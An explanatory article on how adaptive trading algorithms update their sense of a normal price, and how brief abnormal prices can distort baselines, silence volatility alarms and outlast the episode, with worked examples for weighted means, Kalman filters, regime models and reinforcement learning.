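# How adaptive trading algorithms can learn abnormal prices as normal, and what that means for flash crashes

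## What is an adaptive trading algorithm, and how does it learn a normal price?

An adaptive trading algorithm is a computer program that buys and sells financial instruments automatically and changes its estimates or behaviour in response to recent market data. To assess whether a share is cheap or expensive, it compares the price with a baseline, which is its current estimate of what is normal. The baseline mainly covers price, but also volatility (how much the price moves), trading volume and the relation between one instrument and another. Because the baseline comes from recent data, a few minutes of false or distorted prices can skew it, and the program then evaluates its next trade against a bad standard. This could start or deepen a flash crash, a very fast, deep price move that largely reverses within minutes or hours, although no public case shows a learning algorithm causing one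 in this way.

### The market the algorithm trades in

Most modern exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers. A trader who wants to name a price sends a limit order, an offer to buy or sell a given quantity at that price or better. The order stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which is matched with the best offers in the book.

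*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner, Fearnley, Savani and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The best bid (the highest price anyone offers to pay) is 100.00, and the best ask (the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell) is 100.50. The spread between them is 0.50, and the mid-price, halfway between them, is 100.25. Thirteen units are for sale at 100.50 and twelve more at 101.00. A market order to buy twenty units takes all thirteen at 100.50 and another seven at 101.00. This raises the best ask to 101.00 and the mid-price to 100.50, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. Each trade that the exchange reports, with its price, is called a print, and many baselines are calculated from prints.

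A market maker keeps offers in the book by continuously offering both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. In the same example, a market maker who bids 99.50 and asks 101.00 for 100 units each makes 150 if both orders trade. If only one trades, the market maker is left with an inventory, a stock of shares bought or owed, and loses money if the price moves the wrong way before the other order trades.

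Algorithms accounted for 74% of transactions on Dutch trading venues in November 2020, according to AFM's *Algorithmic Trading* (2023), a bulletin from the Dutch financial-markets regulator. The regulator distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out orders that someone else has decided on, from trading algorithms, which make the investment decisions themselves. The fastest algorithms are used in high-frequency trading. Πρωτόπαπας, in *Online Learning for Market Making*, quotes the EU's legal definition, which has three elements: equipment that minimises delay, such as a computer placed next to the exchange's own; a system that starts, routes and executes orders with no human involved in individual trades; and a high rate of messages during the day. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026) presents a prototype that rebuilds the order book and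 predicts prices inside the network equipment within microseconds. A hybrid version, which shares the work with other hardware, handled about 45% of the traffic directly on the network switch.

At such speeds, an error can have large effects before a person can react. On 2 May 2022, a trader in Europe mistyped the size of a large portfolio order. The trading system began splitting the order into many small pieces and sending them to several exchanges, and share prices plunged until they triggered the exchanges' automatic halts. According to the AFM, hard-coded controls at the firm and the exchanges stopped the rest of the order, but only after many pieces had gone out. The AFM's explanation of the crash does not involve learning by the algorithm.

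### Why a fixed model goes stale

Patterns in a market do not last. A link between order flow and the next price move that held in June may be weak by September, because other traders have found it or a central bank has changed interest rates. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. Πρωτόπαπας concludes that market makers need to update their models, because nothing guarantees that the statistical pattern behind the data will stay the same for any length of time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hawkes-Structured Networks for Market Making*, Acero, Plank and Zhang (2026) argue that market-making models that estimate the pattern of incoming orders once and then optimise against that estimate cannot adapt well when the pattern changes, and their performance may suffer badly.

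Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023), in *Detecting Toxic Flow*, observed the decay in data on real trades. Their data, from the currency broker LMAX, cover 462,023 euro–dollar trades by six clients between 28 June and 21 October 2022. They call a trade toxic if the client could reverse it at a profit within a set time, which would mean a loss for the broker. With a limit of 30 seconds, 58% of the trades were toxic. The broker wants to know how likely each trade is to be toxic as it arrives, to decide whether to keep the position or pass it on to the wider market.

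The researchers trained several models on roughly the first month of data and ran them on the remaining twelve weeks. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and was not updated after training. Another was a neural network, which a method called PULSE updated once the outcome of a trade was known. Updating the network and making a new prediction took less than a millisecond in total. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it ranked a toxic trade above a benign one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The forest did best at the start of the twelve weeks but then declined, while the network's performance stayed steady.

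This is good evidence that a frozen model can decay within weeks. It is weaker evidence about how much live updating helps, because the comparison is between a live neural network and a frozen forest, which are different kinds of model. Updating also doesn't help if the updated quantity carries no information. Another benchmark, the running share of past trades that had turned out toxic, was updated with every new outcome and still scored close to 0.5 throughout.

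### Fixed rules, retraining and online learning

A firm can keep the rules and thresholds in its algorithm fixed until a person changes them. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the regulator AFM on a 2022 investigation of several high-frequency firms, gives the example of a rule that experienced traders might write, which is to buy if the price has risen by more than 1% over the past ten seconds, on the assumption that it will keep rising.

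A firm can also retrain its model by fitting it again on weeks or months of stored data, testing it on data not used in the fitting, and then deploying the new version. Between retrainings, the weights (the numbers that set how strongly each input counts) stay fixed. Cartea and colleagues retrained their frozen models weekly as a robustness check.

In online learning, the program updates its model after each new observation while the model is in use, instead of replacing it with separate versions. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body for wholesale markets, gives an illustrative example of a currency dealer that works this way. The dealer's models for predicting prices, assessing its own positions and estimating trading costs all update continuously from live data.

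Online learning differs from very frequent retraining in when people can check the data. With weekly retraining, somebody can first look at the week's data and remove an hour when the price feed was broken, then compare the new version with the old one. An online learner has already learned from the bad hour by the time anybody looks.

European supervision relies on testing each new version of an algorithm, which fits online learning poorly. In February 2026 the EU's markets authority, ESMA, issued a briefing on algorithmic trading. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that it is meant to help national supervisors judge whether firms comply with the rules. Firms must test after every material change, which includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading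 in the EU*. A firm can easily test a retrained model under this rule, but an online learner makes thousands of modifications a day, each too small to test. ESMA evidently recognised this problem. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* lists among ESMA's expectations that firms manage the risk of small changes adding up to an untested material change in output.

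### Where the adaptation sits

The obvious way for a model to adapt is to change its weights, and PULSE shows how a firm can make that practical. The network that Cartea and colleagues used has about 38,700 parameters, and updating all of them after each trade would take about 190 gigabytes of memory per step. They first trained the whole network offline and recorded the path its parameters took. From that path they extracted twenty directions in which the parameters of the inner layers tend to move. In live use, the program adjusts only the position along those directions and the hundred weights of the last layer. These 120 numbers are less than half a percent of the original total, and updating them takes less than a megabyte of memory. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) modifies the method to solve for the inner-layer and last-layer updates together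 instead of separately.

Running statistics are a less conspicuous place for an algorithm to store its sense of a normal price. Most models take in relative prices instead of raw ones, such as the distance from a recent average in units of recent volatility. Suppose a program sells whenever the price is more than two standard deviations above its rolling average. On a quiet morning the average is 100.00 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so a price of 100.05 is 2.5 deviations above the average and the program sells. In a more volatile afternoon the average is the same, but the standard deviation has grown to 0.04. Now 100.05 is only 1.25 deviations above the average, so the program does nothing, even though its rule and weights haven't changed.

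The third place is the model's memory of recent data. The market maker that Acero and colleagues designed keeps a buffer of the latest orders and reduces them to a few sums, in which each order counts for less as it ages. A neural network uses those sums, the price, the inventory and the time left to work out how far from the mid-price to quote. Training sets the weights, including how quickly old orders fade. If the weights never changed after training, the quotes would still change with every burst of buying or selling. Even the AFM's ten-second rule has a memory of this kind, since it compares the current price with the price ten seconds ago.

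A model that a firm says "does not learn in production" may therefore still change its behaviour, even if its weights stay fixed. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a more recent study by the regulator, the AFM, warns that the behaviour of self-learning systems can drift because of changes in the data, regime shifts or feedback from the market, even when the code stays the same.

### The updating rules

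Much of the mathematics comes down to a single pattern. The program compares the latest observation with its estimate and moves the estimate part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

**The exponentially weighted mean** is the plainest case. Let xₜ be the price at print number t, mₜ the baseline after that print, and α (alpha) the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The gap is the latest price minus the baseline price, gₜ = xₜ − mₜ₋₁. Then

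mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + α gₜ

With a learning rate of 0.01 per print, a baseline of 100.00 and a print at 100.10, the gap is 0.10 and the baseline moves to 100.001. That is hardly a movement at all. But if the price stays at 100.10, each further print closes another hundredth of the gap that remains. After n prints the share still open is (1 − α)ⁿ. The half-life, the number of prints needed to close half of a lasting gap, is

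half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

which comes to about 69 prints for a learning rate of 0.01. After 69 prints the baseline stands near 100.05, after 138 near 100.075, and after about 230 it has closed nine-tenths of the gap. In a calm market, where prints scatter a few hundredths above and below a steady value, the pushes up and down nearly cancel and the baseline barely stirs. That is the attraction of a small learning rate.

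**The exponentially weighted variance** applies the same idea to volatility. Writing vₜ for the variance after print t,

vₜ = (1 − α)(vₜ₋₁ + α gₜ²)

and the square root of vₜ is the standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02. A gap of 0.02 leaves it almost exactly where it was, which is sensible, since a gap of that size is what the estimate predicts. A gap of 0.04 raises it by about 1.5%, to 0.0203. The square in the formula makes large gaps count out of proportion, and under stress that matters a good deal. Many programs compute the variance from the changes between successive prices and leave the distance from the mean out of it, but the rule has the same shape.

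**The Kalman filter** answers a question that the weighted mean leaves open, namely where the learning rate should come from. The filter assumes that there is a true price which nobody observes. Between prints the true price takes a random step with variance D (for drift). Each print then shows the true price plus a random error with variance N (for noise), for instance because trades alternate between the bid and the ask. The program keeps an estimate mₜ of the true price and a variance Uₜ, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. At each print it goes through these steps:

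uncertainty before the print: U⁻ = Uₜ₋₁ + D

gain: Kₜ = U⁻ / (U⁻ + N)

new estimate: mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + Kₜ (xₜ − mₜ₋₁)

new uncertainty: Uₜ = (1 − Kₜ) U⁻

The gain Kₜ is a learning rate that the filter works out for itself. When the estimate is shaky compared with the print, the gain is close to 1 and the estimate jumps towards the print. When prints are noisy and the estimate is firm, the gain is close to 0. If D and N stay constant, the gain soon settles at a value that depends only on their ratio, λ = D/N:

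K = (−λ + √(λ² + 4λ)) / 2

| Ratio of drift variance to noise variance (λ) | Steady gain (K) | Half-life in prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.62 | under 1 |

When λ is small, the gain is roughly its square root. A programmer who sets a learning rate of 0.01 is therefore assuming, intentionally or not, that the true price typically moves from one print to the next by about a hundredth of the noise in a single print. The formula for the gain doesn't include the prices or the gaps, so a plain Kalman filter applies the same share to a huge gap as to a tiny one, unless the programmer adds a rule that re-estimates D and N from the data.

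If the programmer sets D to zero, on the assumption that the truth never moves, the gain shrinks with every observation instead of settling. In the simplest case, the filter becomes an ordinary average, in which the thousandth observation has a weight of one thousandth. The running share of toxic trades in *Detecting Toxic Flow* is an average of this kind. PULSE partly shares this property. Cartea and colleagues derive it from a version of the filter that assumes the parameters don't drift, and in their equations each outcome adds to the certainty about the weights and nothing reduces it. Its steps must therefore tend to shrink as trades accumulate. This did no visible harm over twelve weeks, but it shows that an algorithm can learn from every trade without learning quickly.

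**The hidden Markov model** drops the idea of gradual drift. James Hamilton introduced it to economics in 1989, in a study of American business cycles, and traders use it for regimes, stretches of time in which prices follow one statistical pattern. Take two regimes, calm and stressed. The program cannot observe which one holds, so it keeps a probability πₜ that the market is stressed after observation t. Let a be the chance that a calm market stays calm until the next observation, and b the chance that a stressed market stays stressed. Before the new observation arrives, the probability of stress is

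π⁻ = b πₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)(1 − πₜ₋₁)

The program then looks at the latest price change and asks how likely a change of that size would be in each regime. With f_stress and f_calm for those likelihoods, Bayes' rule gives

πₜ = π⁻ f_stress / (π⁻ f_stress + (1 − π⁻) f_calm)

Suppose that price changes have a standard deviation of one tick (the smallest price step) in calm markets and three ticks in stressed ones, that a is 0.99 and b is 0.95, and that the probability of stress is 2%. Before the next observation, this probability rises to 2.9% because regimes sometimes switch. Then the price moves by half a tick. A move that small is about 2.7 times as likely in a calm market as in a stressed one, so the probability of stress falls to 1.1%. The program's normal level of volatility is a blend of the two regimes, weighted by πₜ. This baseline can stay nearly constant for hours and then switch within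 a few observations, which no weighted mean with a small learning rate can do.

**Reinforcement learning** revises something else again. The rules above estimate a quantity, and separate code decides what to do about it. A reinforcement-learning program learns the value of actions by trying them and recording what they earn. In one common version it keeps a number Q(s, a) for each market situation s and action a, its estimate of the total reward that follows from taking that action there. After it acts, receives a reward R and finds itself in a new situation s′, it updates:

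Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, γ (gamma) is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the new situation. The bracket is again a gap, between what the action seems to have been worth and the value the program had recorded for it. If the recorded value is 2.00, the reward is 1.00, the discount is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 2.00, the gap is 0.80, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves the recorded value to 2.008.

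Market prices influence this kind of learner through its reward. Spooner and colleagues built a simulated market maker that chose among ten actions: nine pairs of buy and sell quotes at different distances from the mid-price, and one order to clear its inventory. The obvious reward is profit, which includes the gain or loss on the inventory whenever the mid-price moves. That reward regularly made learning unstable and did not give the best results, because it also rewarded the program for lucky bets on the direction of the price. A reward that reduced the gains on inventory but counted the losses in full gave steadier learning and better returns.

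What a market maker can learn also depends on what it does. *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book* (2026) analyses a learner for which what it sees of the market depends on the spread it quotes, and which gets informative feedback in exactly the rounds when it earns nothing. It can still learn. When prices vary independently around an unknown mean, its total shortfall against the best fixed choice grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

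The AFM found no reinforcement learning at the firms it examined in 2022, although most of them thought it promising. Their models learned from labelled examples to predict a price, and hard-coded rules turned the prediction into orders.

### Clock time and event time

A half-life of 69 prints has no fixed length in minutes. A program can measure time by the clock or by counting events, such as prints or changes in the order book. This choice determines how fast its baseline moves when trading speeds up.

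The two measures differ widely for the LMAX trades. The median time between transactions was 1.8 seconds, but the 462,023 trades would have been about 16 seconds apart if they had been spread evenly around the clock over the weekdays of that period. The trades evidently came in bursts with long lulls between them. For a program with a learning rate of 0.01 per print, a half-life of 69 prints would last about two minutes at the median pace and about eighteen minutes at the average pace.

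The program can instead fix the half-life in seconds by making the learning rate depend on the time since the last update. If H is the desired half-life and Δt the time elapsed, both in seconds, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−Δt/H). A print then gets more weight the longer the gap before it. A Kalman filter gives a similar result if the drift variance D grows with the time elapsed.

Real designs mix clock time and event time. The program that Spooner and colleagues built acts whenever the order book changes, so its decisions come at irregular intervals. In the network of Acero and colleagues, old orders fade with clock time, but the buffer holds a fixed number of orders. A 500-order buffer would cover 50 seconds in a market with ten orders a second, but only five seconds in a market with a hundred. Cartea and colleagues gave their models statistics on three clocks, which count seconds, transactions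 and volume traded, over windows of increasing length. In their data, the transaction and volume clocks added nothing to the network's accuracy. They tested prediction over a few months of ordinary trading, so the result is little evidence of which clock is safer in a rush.

### What a real baseline is usually about

Some strategies, such as those that bet on prices returning to their recent mean, keep a slow average of past prices and trade by comparing the current price with it. Most market makers don't work this way, because a market maker that quoted around a 69-print average would be offering outdated prices to faster traders, who would trade at those prices and leave it with a loss.

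In its 2023 bulletin, the AFM describes in simplified form a structure it found at several high-frequency trading firms. A model uses the live order book and the prices of related products to compute a theoretical price that changes continuously. The algorithm buys if the theoretical price is above the current price and sells if it is below. The model's inputs include the quantity on offer, the imbalance between buyers and sellers, the price trend and volatility, each measured over many short windows, some of them microseconds long. Recent data predict better than older data, so this kind of price baseline depends almost entirely on recent data.

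A program that follows the current price can still use slower baselines for other quantities. The market maker that Spooner and colleagues designed centers its quotes on the current mid-price, but uses a moving average of the market's half-spread to decide how far from that price to place them. With the mid-price at 100.25, an average half-spread of 0.25 and a setting of two half-spreads, it bids 99.75 and asks 100.75. Both quotes move with the mid-price when it jumps, but if the market's spread doubles, the distance between them widens only gradually, as the moving average rises. Volatility works in much the same way. For options, whose value depends on how much the underlying price is likely to move, the AFM found that firms used machine learning largely to calibrate quantities such as volatility, which then feed into the trading.

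The remaining slow quantity is the relation between instruments. Some models price an asset from its inferred relation to others, which the AFM calls correlated pricing. Suppose a program quotes prices for a fund that holds the shares in an index, and also tracks a future on that index. Over the past hour, the fund has traded on average 0.30 below the future. When the future rises by 1.00, the program immediately raises its quotes for the fund by 1.00, without waiting for a trade in the fund. Its price for the fund is as current as the future's last trade. The program learns only the 0.30 gap, using the same updating rules with the difference between the two prices in place of xₜ.

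## How can a few minutes of abnormal prices become the new normal?

An adaptive trading algorithm updates its baseline in the same way for abnormal prices as for ordinary ones, and its updating rules include no test of whether a price is right. Absorption happens when an abnormal price lasts for enough recorded trades that the baseline moves most of the way towards it and the price no longer looks abnormal.

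Markets can swing sharply within a few minutes. In April 2025, a false post on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, according to the AFM, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then lost that gain.

In a simplified example, a share trades at 100 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and one print a second. The price drops to 90, stays there for three minutes and returns to 100. The cause has nothing to do with the company; perhaps a data feed broke, or one large order emptied the book. The program keeps a weighted mean and a weighted variance, both with a learning rate of 0.01. All the figures for this share are illustrative, calculated from the updating rules rather than measured in a market. They leave out the small scatter of prints around 90 and 100, which would hardly change them.

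### The baseline follows the price down

The first print at 90 leaves a gap of 10, and the baseline moves by a hundredth of that, to 99.90. After a minute it stands at 95.47 and after two minutes at 92.99. After three minutes, or 180 prints, it stands at

90 + 10 × 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 91.64

Then the price goes back to 100, which is now 8.36 above the baseline. The price that the program treated as normal three minutes earlier looks much too high.

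At the moment of recovery, the 180 prints from those three minutes carry 84% of the total weight in the mean, even though three minutes is less than 1% of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. This is because the mean gives recent prices more weight. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, describes the same problem in a common family of time-series models, where outliers just before the forecast can do severe damage because the latest observations have the largest coefficients.

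*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* shows how far a single error can pull a baseline, using Dow Jones index returns from 2019 to 2024 with erroneous data points in early 2021 and early 2023. A weighted mean with a learning rate of 0.095 moved well away from normal returns at each error. These errors were isolated, and a run of them pulls the baseline further.

For a market maker that quotes around the current price, the example applies to a quantity that changes more slowly, such as the 0.30 by which a fund normally trades below a future. If false prints put the fund 10.30 below the future for three minutes, the learned difference grows to 8.66. When the fund returns to 0.30 below the future, the program calculates that it is 8.36 too expensive, even though the program's price for the future was correct throughout.

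### The alarm goes quiet first

Suppose the program raises an alarm whenever a print is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. A print at 90 is 100 standard deviations away, so it should trigger the alarm. But the program also uses these prints to update the standard deviation, so abnormal prices can raise it and make later ones less likely to trigger the alarm.

| Print at 90 | Baseline before the print | Standard deviation before the print | Distance in standard deviations |
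|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100.00 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 2nd | 99.90 | 1.00 | 9.9 |
| 3rd | 99.80 | 1.40 | 7.0 |
| 5th | 99.61 | 1.95 | 4.9 |
| 8th | 99.32 | 2.52 | 3.7 |
| 12th | 98.95 | 3.06 | 2.9 |
| 70th | 95.00 | 5.00 | 1.0 |

One print multiplies the standard deviation by ten. By the twelfth print the alarm has stopped, even though the baseline has fallen by only about 1.05 and is still almost 9 above the price. The variance adjusts faster than the baseline because it squares the gaps between the price and the baseline. For the same reason, outliers distort estimates of variance more than they distort other statistics, as *A comparison of two methods for detecting abrupt changes in the variance* (2016), a paper on climate records, warns.

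A bigger shock would not keep the alarm going for longer. While the price sits at 90, the program's weighted data form two clumps, the old prints near 100 with a total weight of r and the new ones at 90 with a weight of 1 − r. The baseline is therefore 10r above the price. The variance of such a mixture is close to 100 × r(1 − r), so the distance in standard deviations is

10r / √(100 r(1 − r)) = √(r / (1 − r))

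The size of the drop cancels out, so after any large shock, an alarm set at three standard deviations stops once the baseline has moved a tenth of the way to the new price. If the price fell to 50, the first print would be 500 standard deviations away, but the twelfth would still be less than three away.

A faster baseline doesn't help either. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) tested moving averages on production data from computer systems and concluded that they were unsuited to real-time alarms because they lag behind the data. It notes that a shorter window can follow the data more closely. In the example, however, making the baseline faster by raising the learning rate to 0.05 silences the alarm by the fourth print.

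A variance computed from successive price changes fails in another way. *Detection of Sparse Anomalies in High-Dimensional Network Telescope Signals* (2022) monitors internet traffic with a rule that takes a weighted average of the squares of a series that varies around zero. If this rule is applied to price changes with a normal standard deviation of 0.10, it raises an alarm at the first print at 90 and stops at the second, because the price has not moved again. The jump back to 100 three minutes later measures about 24 standard deviations and sets off another alarm. The variance does not distinguish the alarm for the false price from the alarm for the correction.

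All of this assumes that prints that trigger the alarm still update the baseline. A gate can exclude them from the update, as *TrackShield* (2026) does in a monitor for video-tracking systems.

### Absorption takes prints, not minutes

The baseline needs about 229 prints to close 90% of a lasting gap. That takes nearly four minutes at one print a second, but only about 11 seconds at twenty prints a second. At that faster rate, the full three minutes at 90 would contain 3,600 prints, enough to bring the baseline to 90.00.

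At twenty prints a second, the program's alarm shrinks in proportion, with the eleven intervals between the first print and the twelfth lasting 0.55 seconds in total. Johnson and Zhao, in *Brave new world*, a review for the British government's Foresight programme, put the limits of human response at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. They argue that a person with a stop button could in principle intervene in a crash that lasts minutes, but not in one that lasts less than a second. By that measure, someone could still step in during the three-minute episode, but the program's warning would end before anyone could respond.

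A program that sets its half-life in seconds avoids this acceleration. With a half-life of 69 seconds, its baseline ends the episode near 91.64 regardless of how many prints arrive, but its alarm still stops after about eleven seconds.

### A filter that raises its own learning rate

With a drift-to-noise ratio of 0.0001, a plain Kalman filter responds to the shock almost exactly as the weighted mean does, and its estimate ends the three minutes at 91.65. But the filter is overconfident. If the noise variance is 0.01, its standard error is about 0.01. The first false print moves the estimate by 0.10, ten times the standard error, yet the standard error stays the same. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* proves more generally that a single contaminated observation can shift a standard Kalman filter's estimate by an arbitrarily large amount.

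Programmers rarely know the right variances for the filter, so they often let it re-estimate them. *Learning Vehicle Trajectory Uncertainty* (2022) describes a common rule that raises the drift variance when the gaps are larger than the filter's theory predicts. If the gaps are 10 and the theory predicts 0.10, the rule raises it by a very large amount. If the ratio of drift variance to noise variance goes from 0.0001 to 1, the steady gain rises from about 1% to 62%, and five prints bring the baseline to 90.08. The weighted mean would need about eight minutes to reach that level.

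The ratio can climb that far within seconds, because the process feeds on itself. Akhlaghi, Zhou and Huang (2017), in *Adaptive Adjustment of Noise Covariance in Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation*, estimate the drift variance from the corrections that the filter has just made:

new D = f × old D + (1 − f) × (gain × gap)²

Here f is a forgetting factor, the share of the old estimate that survives each step. A large gap produces a large correction, which raises D and therefore the gain, and the next correction is larger still. With f at a cautious 0.99 and the noise variance fixed at 0.01, the example runs like this:

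| Print at 90 | Gain | Baseline after the print |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 99.90 |
| 2nd | 2.0% | 99.71 |
| 3rd | 6.3% | 99.10 |
| 4th | 32% | 96.14 |
| 5th | 90% | 90.59 |
| 6th | 98% | 90.01 |

With the factor of 0.3 that Akhlaghi and colleagues chose for their own application, the generators of a power grid, three prints are enough.

Their full method also re-estimates the noise variance, using the distance that remains between the observation and the corrected estimate. This reverses the result in the example. After the first print, the remaining distance is almost 10, so the estimated noise rises sharply, the gain drops to about a hundredth of one percent, and the baseline has only reached 99.7 after three minutes. Given the same prints, two filters from the same family end up almost ten points apart because one treats the unexpected price as drift and the other treats it as noise.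 The second filter would also barely respond to a genuine fall to 90.

Designers have a reason to prefer the fast filter. Akhlaghi and colleagues tracked a simulated vehicle with the ratio deliberately set wrong. The mean squared error was 0.051 at the correct ratio, 0.099 when the ratio was ten thousand times too high, and 41.4 when it was ten thousand times too low. On clean data, then, learning far too fast does little harm compared with learning far too slowly. The simulated measurements had no outliers, and the researchers caution that a blindly chosen large drift variance would fail on imperfect measurements. A firm that tunes its filter on cleaned historical prices has the same reason to make it fast.

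Other designs raise the gain only briefly. *Uncertainty-Guided Live Measurement Sequencing for Fast SAR ADC Linearity Testing* (2025), a paper on testing electronic converters, describes a program that checks whether the squared gap is too large relative to the variance the filter predicted. If it passes a threshold, the program inflates the filter's uncertainty so that the next few measurements count for more. This keeps the filter from settling too early on a wrong answer. In the share example, the squared gap is about 9,900 times the predicted variance, and the next few measurements are all at 90.

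These rules come from engineering and don't prove what trading firms use, but financial researchers use the same tools for similar reasons. *Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books* (2025) smooths order-book data with the one-dimensional Kalman filter. *Dynamic modeling of mean-reverting spreads for statistical arbitrage* (2008) proposes a live estimation method that is fast enough for high sampling frequencies and whose parameters can follow both sudden and smooth changes.

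### Switching regime is a different error

A program with a hidden Markov model estimates whether the market is calm or stressed, and it may do this without keeping an average price. A false price can still distort that estimate.

Suppose price changes from one print to the next have a standard deviation of 0.05% in a calm market and 0.5% in a stressed one. The probability of stress is 0.1% just before a print, and then the price moves by 0.3%. That is six standard deviations in a calm market but only 0.6 in a stressed one, so the move is about 5.5 million times as likely under stress. By Bayes' rule, the probability of stress rises from 0.1% to 99.98% after this one print. A move of 0.22% would have been enough to make stress more likely than calm.

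The fall from 100 to 90 is a move of 10%, or 20 standard deviations even in the stressed regime, so it is extremely unlikely under either regime. But the model has only these two regimes and none for bad data. Because the move is far more likely under stress than under calm, the model's probability of stress rises to almost 1.

The flip changes what counts as a large move, but not what counts as a normal price. An alarm set at three standard deviations used to sound at a move of about 0.16% and now needs a move of 1.5%. While the price stays at 90, each quiet print is evidence of calm. If a stressed market has a 95% chance of staying stressed from one print to the next, the probability of stress falls to 66% after one quiet print, to 14% after two and to under 2% after three. The program returns to its calm regime within seconds, with the share still at 90. The return to 100 then sets off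 the same sequence again.

Programs that discard their old data when they detect a new regime combine switching and absorption. A changepoint detector estimates how long ago the pattern last changed and uses only the data since then. If it detects a change at the first print at 90, the new baseline may be based on that print alone, which puts it at 90 immediately.

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, ran such detectors on minute-by-minute Dow Jones data from the day in April 2013 when false news on Twitter caused a brief plunge. The standard detector found three changes of regime, while the robust version they propose found none. They count the three as false detections, which is fair in hindsight because the index recovered. The test used real market data and produced a false alarm of the relevant kind, but it covered only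 one day, and the detector was not connected to any trading.

*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* compares a standard change detector with a robust version on simulated data with frequent extreme values, where the true pattern changed on average once every hundred steps. The standard detector repeatedly mistook extreme values for changes and reset its parameters to their starting values. Its errors were larger than those of the robust version, which reset less often and still followed the true changes.

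False data can also distort the program's definitions of the regimes. *Robustification of Elliott's on-line EM algorithm for HMMs* (2013) deals with hidden Markov models that re-estimate their own parameters from financial data, and finds conventional methods poorly equipped for wrong database values and unusual peaks or lows. In the example, if the program updates the variance of the stressed regime with a learning rate of 0.01, multiplied by the probability of stress, the single fall of 10% raises the stressed standard deviation from 0.5% to about 1.1%. Later calm prints barely change this estimate because their probability of stress is close to zero, so the error can go unnoticed until the next stressed market.

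### Why the error outlasts the episode

When the price returns to 100, the weighted mean still reflects the abnormal prices. It moves back toward 100 at the usual rate, closing 1% of the gap with each print.

| Time after the recovery | Baseline | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.64 | 3.70 |
| 1 minute | 95.42 | 4.98 |
| 3 minutes | 98.63 | 3.44 |
| 5 minutes | 99.59 | 1.98 |
| 10 minutes | 99.98 | 0.45 |

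The baseline takes 441 prints, more than seven minutes, to come within 0.10 of the correct price. Recovery from shorter episodes takes longer relative to their length. Ten seconds at a price of 90 lower the baseline by only 0.96, but it then takes three minutes and 45 seconds to get back within 0.10.

The first trade back at 100 is 2.26 standard deviations above the baseline, so it does not trigger the three-deviation alarm. A two-deviation threshold would flag the trade, but as overvalued, even though 100 is the correct price. *Distributionally robust Kalman filtering with volatility uncertainty* (2023) uses that threshold to trigger trades in pairs trading, a strategy that bets on the price difference between two related shares returning to its mean. What the program earns or loses on such a trade depends on what the market does next.

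The standard deviation takes longer than the mean to return to normal. It rises for the first minute, because the program's data are again an almost equal mix of prints at 90 and prints at 100. After that, the variance halves about every 69 prints, but the standard deviation, its square root, halves only about every 138. About thirteen minutes pass before the standard deviation is down to twice its old value, and during that time the program is less sensitive to a second shock. Five minutes after the recovery, a new fall from 100 to 97 would equal thirty of the old standard deviations but only 1.3 of the program's current ones.

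The distortion can last even longer if trading slows after the plunge. Suppose a baseline updates with each trade, and trades arrive twenty times a second during the plunge but once a second afterward. The baseline then moves 90% of the way to the abnormal price in 11 seconds and takes nearly four minutes to move 90% of the way back.

By contrast, the filter with the runaway gain still has a gain close to 90% when the price recovers, so its baseline is back at 99.99 within two prints. The gain remains high after that, and until it fades, the baseline copies nearly every random wobble in the price.

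### Abnormal rewards can change behaviour for longer

Every new trade price corrects a weighted mean, but it may not correct a reinforcement-learning program's estimates, because the program updates its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action.

Suppose a program has ten possible actions in some market situation. The best, A, has a recorded value of 2.00, the runner-up, B, has 1.95, and both values are accurate. As before, the discount is 0.9, the best action in the next situation is worth 2.00, and the learning rate is 0.01. The program chooses A while holding one share, the price drops to 90, and the reward is −10. A's recorded value falls to 1.898, which is below B's, so the program switches to B.

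After that single print, the algorithm learns about A only by exploring. If it picks an action at random in 1% of cases, it tries A once in a thousand decisions. Lifting A above 1.95 again takes 71 ordinary results, or about 71,000 decisions in that situation. At one decision a second, that is roughly three trading days.

The program corrects an overestimate caused by a lucky result much faster. If B had received a reward of +10, its value would have risen to about 2.05 and the program would have chosen it almost every time. Each ordinary result would then have lowered that value, and after 68 decisions, a little over a minute, A would again have had the higher value.

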